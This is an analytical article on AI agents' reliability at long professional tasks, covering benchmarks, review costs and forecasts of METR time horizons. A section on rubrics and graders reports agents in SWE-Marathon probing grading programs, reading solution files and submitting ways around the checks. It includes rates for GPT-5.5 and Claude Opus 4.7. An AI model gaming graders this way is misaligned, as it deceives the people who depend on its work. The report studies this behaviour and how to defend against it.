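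Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. According to the formula, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made GPT-5's run about five times as long. Newer models have replaced all of these.

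A sensible agent would write a three-line program to add up the numbers, but no program can decide whether an email from the finance director overrides a bank's memo. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs, labelled by other researchers, from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because an agent may repeat itself only for lack of a better idea.

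Removing old turns from the history helped a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, keep going for longer, and the fewer recent turns it was shown, the better it did. The finding that a larger context window helps can still be true, because the tasks are very different. For the running total, a model needs just the latest figure, so older turns can only do harm. In the fund task, an older turn might be the only place where the cents appear. A good harness would have to remove the mistakes and keep the facts, which is hard when nobody has checked which entries are correct.

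### Learning during a run

A best score can rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing, so *EdgeBench* compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend twelve hours on a task, using 17 tasks. In the first, it worked continuously and kept its files, history and feedback. In the second, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted.

The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six attempts scored 36.1, so about seven points came from building on earlier work. This is good evidence that extra hours help a current model by more than just giving it extra chances at a good score, although no expert worked under the same time limit.

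The benefit of each extra hour declines, however. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The researchers describe the average best score S after t hours with the formula:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. The fit is extremely close and held up in runs of up to 72 hours on a smaller set of tasks. The researchers call the formula a scaling law, but several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. On individual tasks, progress often stops for hours and then jumps, so the formula can't predict when a particular job will be finished.

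One of those jobs was to reproduce the analysis of the first gravitational wave physicists detected. An agent using GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions in twelve hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. It still raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, because it kept the version that worked and repaired one part at a time. Few managers would comment on 224 drafts, so an agent in an ordinary job would have much less feedback to learn from.

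Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models start at about the same level, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved roughly eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) did.

### What carries over to the next day

After a few months in a job, an employee knows where to find reliable figures, how the boss likes a report to look and which shortcut caused trouble last time. Such knowledge is a large part of why the engineer can fix a billing fault in two hours when the contractor needs eight. An agent that learns nothing between days starts each day without it, as the contractor does.

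Doing a job normally doesn't change the model. An agent carries over only the text that its harness saves and later puts back into the context window, such as notes about a user's preferences or instructions for a procedure that worked. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents that work this way. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a "ladder" of five assignments in the same role.

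In one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then uses that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers about chips the company has already sold. For the notice, it must rerun tests from the second and fourth assignments on an even older version of the design.

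An agent has to meet every criterion of an assignment, 26.9 on average, to unlock the next one. If it fails, the ladder ends and its remaining assignments count as failures. The agent does all the ladders in a fixed order and keeps its saved notes throughout. In one version of the test, it gets a single attempt at each assignment. In the other, it learns which broad category of the rubric it failed and can revise its work once.

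Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness did best, passing 42.2% of assignments with one attempt and 47.7% with a revision. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% with a revision. The table shows Opus 5's results at each level when it could revise.

| Assignment | Ladders that got past it, out of 120 | Success rate among ladders that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 47 | 69% |
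| 4 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 28 | 70% |

The agent completed only 28 ladders (23.3%), but its success rate didn't fall any further after the second assignment. An agent with perfect memory and a 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 24% of ladders (0.75⁵), so the low completion rate doesn't mean that the agent forgot more and more. The table can't rule out forgetting, though, because later assignments have longer rubrics and the ladders that get that far may be the easier ones.

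Measuring what the saved notes contribute would require rerunning the same agents with their notes erased before each ladder. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't include it. Without it, the scores mix how capable an agent is with how much it has learned.

The harness makes a large difference. The same six models' average pass rate on assignments was 9.6 percentage points higher in the Hermes-Agent harness than in OpenClaw, and the gap was 11.4 points when they could revise. Better memory could be the reason, but so could better tools or greater persistence. With a revision allowed, all six models ran for longer in Hermes-Agent, partly because they got further up the ladders.

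As with DAYJOB, errors by the AI judge may make the scores too low. The judge agreed with human graders on 96.9% of criteria. If half of its errors were rejections of correct work, and the errors were independent, the judge would fail about a third of perfect submissions.

### When something changes overnight

Remembering yesterday's work can be a disadvantage if the facts have since changed. *ClawMark* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks that each cover two to six simulated working days. The agent has files, email, a calendar, a spreadsheet and a knowledge base. Between days, the test software changes some of their contents. The morning's message mentions only some of these changes.

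In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days. On one of those days, a new warehouse sensor log and a new access log entry appear, and someone overwrites the table of rates, all without notifying the agent. The agent is not allowed to approve or reject the claim before the fire department's final report arrives. Ordinary programs check the outcome of each task against 6 to 29 criteria.

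Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 75.8 out of 100, but met every criterion on only 14% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion most often, on 20% of tasks. These models are from early 2026, and each attempted every task only once.

On the three-day tasks, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, when the first changes appear. Opus 4.6's score fell from 80.6 to 69.0. The models didn't do the same tasks without the changes, so these drops may only mean that the second day's work was harder. The individual checks are better evidence, because models failed 56.5% of those that tested whether they had noticed a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks.

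A person would often miss such a change too, and *ClawMark* has no human scores for comparison. Missing a change needs a different fix than forgetting does. An agent with perfect notes from Monday might be more likely to use Monday's rates on Wednesday, since it would see no need to open the table again. It would have to record when it last checked each fact and recheck the ones that could have changed.

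Models were almost as bad at updating the right records, failing 53.6% of the checks for this. An agent can work out the correct figure and mention it in a message, but if it doesn't update the shared spreadsheet, its colleagues will start the next day with the old figure.

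## Who catches the mistakes, and what does checking cost?

An outdated figure in a shared spreadsheet does no harm if someone notices it in time. An agent that works alone all day has to notice such errors itself. Before it hands over its work, it should check that the request's premise is true, the inputs are right, the conclusions follow from them, and the job is finished.

Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. In DAYJOB's fund task, recalculating the totals would not reveal the price in cents, because the arithmetic is correct. Comparing every input with its source would reveal it, but wouldn't help when the request is wrong. A program can pass every test its author wrote and still lack a feature the customer ordered.

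### A "textbook" diagnosis

One DAYJOB task tests whether an agent questions the premise. A clinician at an urgent-care centre says a patient has "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face. The clinician plans to discharge the patient on prednisone, a steroid, but first wants someone to look at the lab results. The folder contains nine PDFs, seven of which are administrative forms.

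The chart doesn't fit the diagnosis very well. The patient has slightly slurred speech, and neck pain after moving heavy furniture. The facial exam notes don't mention the forehead or whether the eyelids close. Doctors check the forehead because Bell's palsy normally weakens it, while a stroke often doesn't. Neck pain after heavy lifting can be a sign of arterial dissection, a tear in an artery wall that can cause a stroke.

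GPT-5.6 Sol read the lab results and found it reasonable to start prednisone and send the patient home. Finley and colleagues report that the model's reasoning raised a blood-vessel problem as a possible cause of both the weak face and the sore neck, but concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary." To pass, the agent must challenge the diagnosis, advise against prednisone until doctors have ruled out a dissection or stroke, and recommend an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes.

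The model went wrong in deciding whether to contradict the clinician, who had asked only about the lab results. It evidently had the medical knowledge and had found the warning sign, so a larger context window or better notes wouldn't have helped.

A Grok model with the same record connected the neck pain and the incomplete examination to a possible arterial injury, and recommended holding the discharge. But Grok 4.6 failed a similar task, which was to write a transfer summary for a patient about to have surgery to remove dead tissue from an amputation stump. The chart described a painful, growing ulcer that two courses of antibiotics hadn't helped, which suggests pyoderma gangrenosum, an inflammatory disease that surgery can make worse. Grok 4.6 gathered these facts but still recommended aggressive surgery.

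An agent can't question every request, though. Suppose 2% of requests have a false premise, and an agent catches all of them but also flags 10% of the sound requests. Out of 100 requests, it would flag two correctly and about ten wrongly. A busy clinician would probably soon stop reading the warnings.

### What an agent can find by looking again

An agent can find mistakes in a document's appearance relatively easily, because it can look at the finished page. The prompt that removed the black squares from GPT-5's PDFs in GDPval ended with a checklist. Patwardhan and colleagues had the agent inspect every page, match each instruction in the request to the part of the deliverable that addressed it, and then open the final files once more. If the agent found a formatting problem, it had to fix it and repeat the checklist from the beginning.

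Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in AA-Briefcase. In June 2026, the two models with the best ratings for presentation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked at images of files an average of 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. Looking probably helps, since GPT-5's work improved when the prompt made it look, though stronger models might also make better slides for other reasons and happen to look more often.

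It helps much less with the content. An agent that rereads a memo with a wrong price in it will find that the memo agrees with its calculations, because it used the same wrong price in both.

GPT-5.5 classified 526 failed attempts at SWE-Marathon's programming jobs and found inadequate checking in 524 of them. Desai and colleagues conclude that better testing could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. But nearly any failed attempt would count as inadequately checked, because an agent that had found its mistake would usually have tried to fix it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the faults the agents could have repaired.

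Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate abilities. AI reviewers gave sound criticism to the agents that spent six days on machine-learning papers, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing the problems.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model starts without the first one's assumptions, so it may catch what the first one missed. But two copies of the same model may well miss the same things. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare four versions of a deliverable and choose the best. This can help if one version is right, but not if all four contain the same mistake.

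AI judges can be quite accurate when they have an expert's rubric, as in APEX-Agents, but a rubric contains much of the answer. DAYJOB's rubric includes the fact that the screen quotes the Nerovexa price in cents, so the judge only has to check whether the memo mentions it. A model reviewing a memo before it goes to a client would have to find such details without a rubric.

In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise good work from a recording of how it was made. They recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. The professionals rated the quality of the output at each step from 1 to 5. The researchers then had several models predict these ratings from the recordings.

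The predictions were poor. GPT-6 Astra did best from video alone, with a rank correlation of 0.35, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.21. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the steps exactly as the professionals did, and 0 would mean no relationship. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 5.00 to steps that the professionals had rated 1, and 4.94 to steps they had rated 5. Always guessing the most common rating would have produced a smaller average error than any of the models did.

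A reviewer that can open the files and redo the calculations might do better than one that only watches a recording. Ratings also depend partly on taste, and there were few low ones to detect. But a reviewer that approves nearly everything is of little use, and some of these models come close to doing so.

Suppose an agent's work is correct 80% of the time, and a second model reviews it and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct work. If the reviewer catches half of the incorrect work, 88% of what passes is correct. To raise that share to 95%, the reviewer would have to catch 80% of the incorrect work.

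### Rubrics in training, and agents that game the grader

Developers can also use experts' rubrics to train a model. The model attempts a task many times, a judge scores each attempt by the share of criteria it meets, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. In the Bell's palsy task, this training would reward an agent for challenging the diagnosis. Criteria that prohibit plausible mistakes would discourage it from raising needless alarms.

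However, the scoring has to give more weight to the most important criteria. If every criterion counted equally, the fund memo that misses only the decisive one would still get 95% of the reward, so training would barely discourage its worst mistake. Higher scores on tasks with rubrics also wouldn't show that a model questions false premises in fields without rubrics.

A grader's score is only a proxy for what people want, because a judge checks only what its rubric lists and a test suite checks only what its tests cover. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and there are sometimes easier ways to raise it than doing the work. For example, if a program has to pass 500 tests, an agent could look up the expected answers and write a program that returns them.

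In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues used a language model to help examine all 1,300 runs and rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the agent did at least one thing that looked like an attempt to cheat, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work that contained a clear way around the checks.

None of those 132 submissions earned any credit. Before accepting a task, the researchers had a "cheating" agent search it for loopholes, and they added several other defences. GPT-5.5 still submitted a way around the checks in 26.0% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the audit can only find cheating that leaves a trace.

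Few employers have defences like these. The person who receives the work often has only an hour to review it, and an agent could satisfy them with work that only looks finished.

### What one attempt costs

A model's attempt is cheap compared with an expert's time. In DAYJOB, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful model, costs an average of $7.10 in healthcare and $11.47 in finance, not counting the judge. The cheapest configurations average 2 cents in healthcare and 4 cents in finance. The most expensive, Claude Fable 5.1, averages $8.70 and $14.76, but Finley and colleagues found that it did worse than Opus 5.5 in both fields.

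One flawless deliverable costs about $29 in healthcare and $48 in finance, calculated by dividing the cost of an attempt by the strict pass rate. That is very little for work that experts expect to take more than a day. But the employer would also receive three flawed deliverables for every good one, and someone would have to identify the good one.

AA-Briefcase costs more. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported averages from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported $22.30 for Fable 5 and $17.79 for the newer Claude Opus 5. With reasoning effort set to "high" instead of "max", Opus 5 cost $10.41 and still scored higher than Fable 5.

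Large software projects can be far more expensive. Desai and colleagues report that a single attempt at a SWE-Marathon job can cost hundreds of dollars. That is still little compared with paying an expert for the 40 to 400 hours such a job would take.

### What review does to the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money models could save on GDPval's public tasks. A task takes an expert 404 minutes on average and costs $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's deliverable takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The table shows how many times faster and cheaper the work becomes under three approaches. In the second, the expert reviews one attempt by the model and does the whole task themselves if the attempt isn't good enough. In the third, the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

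| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review (faster / cheaper) | One attempt, then redo (faster / cheaper) | Repeated attempts (faster / cheaper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× / 5,172× | 0.87× / 0.90× | 0.46× / 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× / 1,265× | 1.02× / 1.06× | 1.06× / 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× / 480× | 1.08× / 1.13× | 1.28× / 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× / 474× | 1.12× / 1.18× | 1.39× / 1.63× |

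An expert takes 404 minutes to do the task. GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster, finishing in about four and a half minutes, but the expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing its output. In 61% of cases the expert has to do the task anyway, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is about 360 minutes, only 44 fewer than without the model. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working without the model.

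Review also limits how much time a better model can save. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each review, so the work would be only 3.6 times faster. If the work were good enough 84.9% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, it would be about 2.3 times faster, assuming the model and the reviewer took as long as before.

The estimate for repeated attempts assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is too optimistic for tasks that an agent fails every time, which were common in APEX-Agents. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert can improve the prompt after a failed attempt and gets faster at reviewing.

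The estimates may be too pessimistic about GPT-5 because they count every deliverable that lost to the professional's as unusable, though many were acceptable. The review times come from graders who also had to compare deliverables, so an ordinary review might be quicker. The estimates also leave out the time spent reviewing a human's work, which would make GPT-5 look better, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would make it look worse.

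### When is it worth trying the model first?

The calculation for a single attempt works for any job. Let c be the cost of the model's attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, p the chance that the work is good enough, and h the cost of having an expert do the job. The employer always pays c and r. With probability 1 − p, the work fails the review and the employer also pays h. This gives:

expected cost = c + r + (1 − p)h

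Trying the model first saves money if this is less than h. Subtracting (1 − p)h from both sides leaves c + r < ph, so the success rate has to be high enough that:

p > (c + r) / h

Suppose the attempt costs $11, about what Opus 5.5 costs on a finance task in DAYJOB. An expert who charges $100 an hour would need eight hours to do the job, for $800, but can review the model's work in one hour, for $100. The break-even success rate is 111/800, or 14%. If the review takes four hours and costs $400, the break-even rate rises to 411/800, or 51%.

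| Success rate | Expected cost, $100 review | Expected cost, $400 review |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $711 | $1,011 |
| 50% | $511 | $811 |
| 80% | $271 | $571 |
| 95% | $151 | $451 |

The break-even rate depends much more on the length of the review than on the price of the model. If the model were free, the break-even rate with a one-hour review would fall only from 14% to 12.5%. In GDPval, reviewing took 27% as long as doing the task. At that ratio, reviewing an eight-hour job would cost about $216, and the break-even rate would be 28%. Opus 5.5's strict pass rate of 23.9% in finance is high enough to break even with a one-hour review, but not with this longer one.

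But the formula assumes that the expert starts from scratch whenever the model fails. If the expert could repair the failed work for $300, the expected cost with a one-hour review would be at most $411, and it would make sense to try even a model that never got everything right. Repairs aren't always that cheap, as Ho found with the article he would rather have rewritten.

### When the reviewer misses an error

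The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Let m be the chance that the reviewer approves a bad deliverable, and L the cost of the resulting damage. The expert redoes the bad work that the reviewer catches, at a cost of h, while the rest costs the employer L:

expected cost = c + r + (1 − p) × [(1 − m)h + mL]

If the model succeeds 80% of the time and each review takes an hour, the expected cost is $271, provided the reviewer catches every bad deliverable. If the reviewer misses one bad deliverable in ten and each miss does $50,000 of damage, the expected cost rises to $1,255, which is more than the $800 the employer would pay the expert to do the work. At that miss rate, trying the model first saves money only if a missed error costs less than about $27,000.

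This comparison assumes the expert makes no mistakes. In the example, 2% of jobs end with an error that nobody caught. If the expert made equally costly errors about as often, the risk would be roughly the same either way, and the model would again be cheaper. To tell which is the better choice, an employer would need to know how often its experts make serious mistakes, and many employers probably don't know that.

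A longer review costs more but should miss fewer errors. Suppose a one-hour review misses 30% of bad deliverables, a four-hour review misses 5%, and 80% of the agent's deliverables are still good. The longer review then has the lower expected cost only if a missed error costs more than $6,800.

A quick review may not be enough. In DAYJOB's fund task, a reviewer could find the wrong price only by comparing the screenshots with the accounting system, which is a large part of the job the manager wanted to hand over. With errors like this, a proper review takes closer to the same effort as doing the work.

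A less reliable agent also needs a more careful reviewer. If bad work can reach the client in no more than 5% of jobs, the reviewer can miss a quarter of the bad deliverables from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but only about 7% of those from an agent that succeeds 24% of the time.

### A company that doubled its output

Experts have limited time for review, no matter how much it would save. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

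The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

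The company relied increasingly on AI to review pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

The study by He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

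Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught few mistakes, or the AI reviews caught those mistakes instead. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company also used AI unusually heavily and set no limits on spending, so other companies may see smaller gains. The results show that a company can get by with less human review for several months without obvious damage, but not that the review was unnecessary.

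Human review has declined more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it.

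AI reviews also add some checking work. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents said they checked whether the AI's comments on a pull request were valid.

### Checking along the way

A person who works alongside an agent can catch mistakes before later work depends on them. The professionals in *KOLAB* worked this way in two recorded sessions of about an hour each, on jobs with at least five connected steps. Of the 692 agent outputs that Hayati and colleagues labelled, the professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

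Outputs that the professionals used unchanged may still have contained errors. Nobody checked afterwards for mistakes the professionals had missed, and they may have looked less closely at work that seemed good. Lawyers modified 41% of the outputs they received, about twice the share of any other group. They may have received worse work, or they may be more careful because a mistake in a contract can be so expensive.

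In one session, an architect asked Claude for a room layout. The architect kept its division of the space but rebuilt the walls in Revit, a building-design program, because the lobby and storage areas didn't work. If the architect had noticed the problem only after Claude had gone on to produce the drawings and cost estimates, much of that work would have had to change too.

Suppose an eight-hour job has four parts, each worth $200 of an expert's time, and the agent gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right 66% of the time. If the expert reviews the work once at the end for $100 and redoes the whole job after any mistake, the expected cost is $386. If the expert instead spends the $100 on four short reviews and redoes any part that failed, the expected cost is $191.

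The saving depends on the expert being available four times during the day, and each interruption takes time from other work. Hayati and colleagues also found that professionals were somewhat less satisfied in sessions where they and the agent did more at the same time, and suggest that working in parallel may take extra coordination.

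## When do forecasters expect reliable eight-hour work?

How long employers will need checks like these depends on how quickly agents become more reliable. If METR's trend continues, an agent will succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks between September 2026 and February 2027. In a spring 2026 survey, the median AI expert gave this an even chance by 2030. Forecasts for when AI will do whole jobs are much later.

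### How fast time horizons double

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but their doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, sevenfold or 17-fold in a year. Newsroom America gives a later figure of four months, which is close to the 131-day estimate.

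Some of the difference is probably real acceleration, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already suggested in 2025. But the choice of tasks also affects the result. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older suite and 89 days with the newer one. The newer suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper. METR also recalculated estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends don't cover exactly the same models.

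The fast rates might also partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for agents, so any trend that starts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a horizon of about five minutes, includes some doublings that took little improvement. However, the pace didn't drop much above that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart 259 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 107 days.

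ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. METR would then have underestimated the best models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Nobody outside METR can test this without more data.

### From three hours to eight

In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was that of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the number of doublings still needed was:

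log₂(480/186) ≈ 1.37

The table counts from 8 May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart. METR can take weeks to test a model and publish the result, so the true starting point is somewhat earlier. The last column uses the logistic curve with k = 0.84. On that curve, 95% success at eight hours requires a 50% horizon of about 260 hours, or about four doublings from 16 hours.

| Doubling time | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 95% success on eight-hour tasks |
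|---|---|---|
| 89 days | September 2026 | May 2027 |
| 131 days | November 2026 | October 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2027 | July 2028 |

These doubling times come from the 50% horizon. METR finds that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. The 95% dates are still much less certain than the 80% ones, because the 16-hour figure for the model's 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If that horizon was 24 hours, the model's curve is flatter and the 95% dates are two to four months later.

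Two of the three projected dates for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability have already passed. The best available check on them is a report that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a work week on METR's new tasks. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about 7 hours 45 minutes at 80%, almost exactly the middle rate's projection for November. This is consistent with the extrapolation but doesn't confirm it, because the work-week figure is rounded and second-hand, and the ratio could easily be larger than five.

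It also covers only METR's kind of software task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam put the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research work at 16 minutes in October 2026. That horizon would need 4.9 more doublings to reach eight hours, which at METR's rates would happen between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Even that may be too early, since Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

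### What the experts were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. For one question, they estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert "8 hours or more". The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

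The institute presents this as a question about METR's benchmark, so a published 80% horizon of at least eight hours would be the natural way to settle it. Taken literally, though, "8 hours or more" is a stricter standard, because an agent with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours would succeed on only about 69% of 16-hour tasks, on the same logistic curve as before. METR's suite of early 2026 couldn't have settled either version very well, because an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 41 hours, and the suite's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

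The panel also predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published its result for Mythos Preview, which showed that most of the rise the panel expected by December had already happened by early May.

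The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, well before 2030. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or doubted that anyone would have a good enough test. The two medians may also come from different people. Still, 2030 looks late for the benchmark itself, and the superforecasters' 2028 is more consistent with the panel's short-run expectations.

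### The projection for written answers

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on the MIT study's short written answers, where an answer only has to be minimally sufficient to count as a success. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports their earlier projection of 80% to 95% by 2029.

The revision barely changes the forecasters' underlying view. In the July study, each year of progress adds roughly 0.4 to the log-odds of success, so one extra year would by itself raise success rates of 80–95% to about 86–97%. The revision also projects success rates at stricter standards in 2030: 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for work better than that.

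The study's formula gives a leading model of August 2025 a 66% success rate on eight-hour tasks. Adding 0.4 a year to the log-odds of success raises that rate to 80% around the middle of 2027, but to 95% only in 2031. METR's trend reaches 80% sooner on its own tasks, and its lead is even bigger at 95%. Because the study's curve is so flat, the last failures disappear slowly even as tasks become easier for models to complete. Mertens and colleagues find that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

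Mertens and colleagues also report that the task length a model can handle doubles every 2.7 months. That is shorter than any of METR's doubling times, but when length hardly affects success, a tiny improvement in performance is enough to double the task length. For superior work, the doubling time is only 1.6 months, although the failure rate takes longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years. They call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving as they have.

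### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for faster progress is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

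Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps make a better one.) If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That is hard to reconcile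 with progress only twice as fast, unless the employees overestimated the benefit or something other than their own work was holding research back.

One possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. If researchers produce ideas twice as fast but each idea still needs a week on the same machines, the queue will grow and progress may not speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, because the company would already have hit the limit. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

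Other forecasters had moved their forecasts earlier before METR's assessment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two of the reasons were METR's newer task suite and METR's results for newer models, so his forecast isn't independent evidence that METR's trend will continue.

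### Limits to training

The fast growth since 2024 may have been a one-off. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. At first, this used a small share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of that computing power, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

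The post therefore predicts a return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. One reader replied that the slowdown is already visible in the 80% horizons, which grew quickly up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to their earlier growth rate. The reply came before Mythos Preview doubled the best 80% horizon, although one model isn't enough to show whether growth has slowed. A slowdown would barely change the projected date for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, which would still be in early 2027. The date for 95% success would move to about September 2028.

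Long tasks may also be harder to train on, as Ngo argued, because developers can gather less data from them. Mertens and colleagues found that large models outperform small ones mostly on short tasks, and suggested that long tasks need extra training in how to combine their parts. But they found that newer models improved by about the same amount at every length, so developers seem to have handled the difficulty of training on long tasks so far.

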